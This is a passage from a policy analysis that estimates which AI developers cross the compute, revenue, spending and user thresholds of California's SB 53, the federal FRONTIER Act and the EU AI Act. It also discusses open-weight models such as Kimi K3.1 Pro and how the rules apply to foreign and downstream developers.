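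| Anthropic | $17.0 billion, Q3 2026 (securities filing) | Spending not found; 1.19 million chips (research estimate) | 1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4, 2025 (speculative research estimate) | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 | Not found |
| Google | Over $100 billion a year (company accounts) | Spending not found; 1.58 million chips (research estimate) | 5.0 × 10^25, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 (rough research estimate) | 53, Gemini 4 Argon | Not found |
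| Meta | Over $100 billion a year (company accounts) | Spending not found; 1.00 million chips (research estimate) | 5.2 × 10^25, Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025, before training ended (research estimate) | Below 55, Muse Wonder | Not found |
| xAI | Not found separately; part of SpaceX | Spending not found; 0.62 million chips (research estimate) | 5 × 10^26, Grok 4, 2025 (research estimate) | Not found | Not found |
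| Amazon | Over $100 billion a year (company accounts) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Microsoft | Over $100 billion a year (company accounts) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Mistral | Not found | Not found | 2.1 × 10^25, Mistral Large 2, 2024 (rough research estimate) | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Not found | Below 55, V4.1-Flash | Not found |
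| Moonshot | Not found | Not found | 3.0 × 10^24, Kimi K2, 2025 (calculated from the company's paper); K3 is larger | 55, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not found |
| Safe Superintelligence | None, July 2026 (policy post) | Spending not found; over $3 billion raised | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Cursor | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the easiest company to classify, even though most of its figures are estimates or leaks. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is 9.4 times the higher compute threshold and 94 times the lower one, so the model would exceed both even if the true figure were half that.

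SB 53's revenue threshold is based on the preceding calendar year, which is 2025. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a news report in Chinese, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly revenue at $10 billion, about 2.6 times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. The earlier figure would therefore be about $3.8 billion. The Straits Times reports "almost three times", which would make it a little over $3.3 billion. On either figure, OpenAI's revenue in that one quarter was more than six times the annual threshold of $500 million.

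Under the FRONTIER Act, a calculation on 1 December 2026 would cover the 36 months from December 2023 to November 2026. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third. The total for those two quarters, $16.7 billion, is above the $5 billion that the "very large" tier requires.

The spending test requires more calculation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $16.7 billion. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. If the money divided the same way, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on development that year. Eleven months of the 2026 budget come to $45.8 billion, and the same split would put $22.9 billion of that into development. Together, the two development figures come to $31.2 billion,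 about three times the $10 billion threshold, without counting salaries or anything from 2024.

The assumption that the split stayed the same hardly matters, because $8.3 billion is already counted for 2025. OpenAI would reach $10 billion if just 4% of its 2026 compute budget had gone to development.

OpenAI also passes the user test, since ChatGPT's search feature alone has more than four times the 45 million EU users required.

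### Moonshot

Moonshot's result under the EU threshold depends on a much smaller difference. Its paper *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both numbers that the standard formula needs. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a third of the EU threshold. But K2's successor uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If K3 learned from the same amount of text, the calculation becomes:

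6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

K3 would then be only 3% below the threshold, which it would cross at 16.0 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in the autumn, is K3 with further training, and that training also counts towards the total. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP. But because the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, Moonshot could in good faith report a figure below the threshold for a model that was slightly above it.

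K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times K2's total, to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That seems unlikely for a company short of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to meet demand for K3. If K3.1 Pro is below 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot's revenue and spending do not matter under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, since both apply the compute test first.

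### Who falls in which tier

Judging by their chips, Anthropic, Google and Meta have probably each crossed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP at least once. Each used more chips at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had already trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google DeepMind's whole stock of chips, running at half its top speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half. The case for Anthropic is weaker than its chips suggest, because it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Its older Claude Opus 4 may also have been below the threshold, since Epoch AI's range for that model runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

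All of these companies clearly meet the revenue threshold. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025. xAI is a young company, but an affiliate rule adds SpaceX's revenue to its own, and SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet.

Development spending is harder to establish, but OpenAI's budget gives a rough guide. OpenAI spent about $4,800 on development in 2025 for each chip it was using at the end of the year. At that rate, Google would have spent $7.6 billion, Anthropic $5.7 billion, Meta $4.8 billion and xAI $2.9 billion. All four would have passed the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold in that year alone. If they kept spending at the same pace through November 2026, Google and Anthropic would also pass $10 billion in total spending since the start of 2025, while Meta would be slightly short and xAI well short.

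This method could be far off, because OpenAI rents nearly all its chips and some of the others own theirs. The bill counts the full price of a chip when the company buys it, so xAI's total could be much higher.

Anthropic also shows why the bill's wording matters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute. Most of that should not count yet, since the bill covers only amounts "paid or incurred", and much of the computing will serve customers anyway.

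| Developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | SB 53, upper tier | FRONTIER Act, top two tiers | 45 million EU users of its AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, very large | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably, very large | Unclear |
| Google | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably, very large | Unclear |
| Meta | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably, large or very large | Unclear |
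| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, large or very large | Unclear |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
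| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Probably not |
| Cursor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the EU threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens and the American one at about 340 trillion.

### Where the rules agree and differ

OpenAI is the only developer that clearly meets all five tests. The four rules that involve compute also cover xAI and probably cover Anthropic, Google and Meta. That fits the stated aim of the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as wanting to cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

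The number of companies is about right, but those companies may not have all the most powerful models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher in October than the models listed for OpenAI and Google, yet Moonshot probably falls outside every American rule in the table. Only the 10^25 threshold is likely to cover Moonshot, and the same is probably true of Mistral, unless Mistral has trained a much larger model since 2024.

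SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act produce the same result for every developer in the table, so the federal bill's monthly spending calculation does not currently change which developers enter the upper tiers. It does help determine whether Meta and xAI must hire an independent verification organisation, which only the "very large" tier requires. It could also affect Mistral or Cursor if either turns out to have crossed 10^26 FLOP, because a company can meet the federal bill's revenue test while earning far less than $500 million a year.

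The revenue tests change the result only for Safe Superintelligence, which they keep out of the upper tiers no matter how large its models are. How serious that gap is depends on what the company has built, which nobody can infer from its lack of sales.

Which developers meet the user threshold depends heavily on which users count. The European Commission designated Google Search, Facebook, Bing, Amazon's shop and Twitter (now X) under the Digital Services Act in 2023, so five of these groups already run a service with more than 45 million users. Counting the users of any service would bring six of the twelve developers into the tier, but four of the six would be there because of search, shopping or social media. Twitter's users would put xAI there too, although many of them may never use Grok.

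### How much depends on missing figures

Of the 60 results in the second table, 14 are firm, 19 are probable and 27 are unclear. Of the unclear results, 18 depend first on training compute and nine on the number of users.

If each developer published one more number, the compute used for its largest training run, all 24 results in the first two columns would become firm. The SB 53 results for Amazon and Microsoft would too, since their revenue is obviously high enough. Alternatively, a regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only each developer's tier. Outsiders could then see which duties each developer has, and most of what companies regard as a trade secret would stay protected.

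The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to whether it changes a tier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. That correction does not affect OpenAI's tier under any of the rules. But a difference of half a trillion tokens in K3's training data, equal to about 3% of K2's training data, could move K3 across the EU threshold.

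Differences in accounting also do not affect which tier Anthropic or OpenAI falls into. 金融界 notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these arrangements, but both companies are far above the revenue thresholds under either method. The choice of method would matter for a smaller developer that sold most of its services through a cloud company. If customers paid $600 million and the developer kept $450 million, it would be in California's upper tier if it counted the full sales and outside it if it counted only its share.

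Securities law solves only part of the disclosure problem. It makes Anthropic publish its revenue, losses and contracts, which investors want to know, but not its training compute. The company's unusual disclosure about training compute came from a co-founder instead. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a law firm's guide, noted when SB 53 became law that few companies had publicly said they had passed 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders still have to guess the training compute of most developers in the table.

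### Open-weight models a few months behind

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a model that compute thresholds can miss. In Willison's October comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and he noted that no open-weight model had done so well against frontier models before.

That score may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A single overall score also hides differences between abilities, so a regulator should not assume that Moonshot is equally close to the leaders in every dangerous ability.

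Even a gap of ten months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Suppose tests show that a closed model can help criminals break into hospital computers, and its developer blocks requests for such help. If open-weight developers have no similar duties, criminals may be able to download a model with the same ability within a year. The tests would still be worth running, because hospitals could use that time to improve their defences. But a rule that covered only the leading companies would mostly delay the danger rather than prevent it.

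*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself reduced the amount of hacking data before publishing the weights. But Franzen lists software security among the model's strengths, and many of the skills used to fix a flaw also help exploit it. An outside test could show how well the change worked, but none of the American rules would require one if the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

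Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download it. A regulator that first heard of the model at the announcement would have had less than two weeks to test it before the weights could no longer be recalled.

American export controls may make this problem worse. They limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum had "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune. Moonshot says in its launch post for K3 that the model's new methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. If K3 used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, matching it with K2's methods would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The export controls therefore encourage Chinese companies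 to build efficient models that the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP does not cover.

The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is a better tool for such cases. A score of 55 would be good evidence for designation, since the leading model scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, though the Commission would probably want to run its own tests.

### Foreign developers that a law covers only on paper

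With a lower threshold, American law would cover Moonshot as written, but it might not be enforceable against the company. SB 53 is not limited to companies based in California, and Baker Botts expects California to apply it to businesses that sell AI products in the state. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is at least as broad, covering any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

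California could sue a Chinese developer that ignored the law, but it would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no property in the United States. The state would have to rely mainly on the company's wish to keep American customers. Moonshot has some reason to care about them, because it sells access to K3.1 Pro in dollars, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. A court order might stop those sales, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

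Mistral, by contrast, is based in France, so EU regulators can inspect its offices and fine it as they would any other European company. Foreign ownership matters less to enforcement than whether a company has staff, assets or customers it wants to keep in the country concerned.

The EU also normally requires non-EU companies to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. If Moonshot's licence qualifies as open source, K3.1 Pro's exact training compute could determine whether the company needs a representative. A representative gives regulators a point of contact but cannot force a company in Beijing to hand over its records.

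American businesses that use a foreign model are easier to regulate than the model's developer. Fortune names Cursor and two others that had used Kimi. The delivery company DoorDash used it for what its technology chief called "lower-level work", and the AI laboratory Thinking Machines used it to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Rules for companies that deploy a model, as in Thomas's proposal, would work here whether or not Moonshot cooperated.

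The present rules put few frontier duties on companies that build on another developer's model. Suppose Cursor had started from a version of Kimi trained with as much compute as K2. Under the Commission's guidelines, Cursor would become the provider of a new model only if its own training used more than a third of K2's total, or about 10^24 FLOP. Even then, the combined total could be as low as 4 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold for systemic risk, so neither Cursor nor Moonshot would have the duties that come with it.

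The answer would change if Cursor did the same with K3. A third of K3's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is about 3.2 × 10^24, which would bring the combined model's total to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor would then be the provider of a model above the EU threshold and would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks. In the United States, the model would remain far below 10^26 FLOP, so neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a frontier model.
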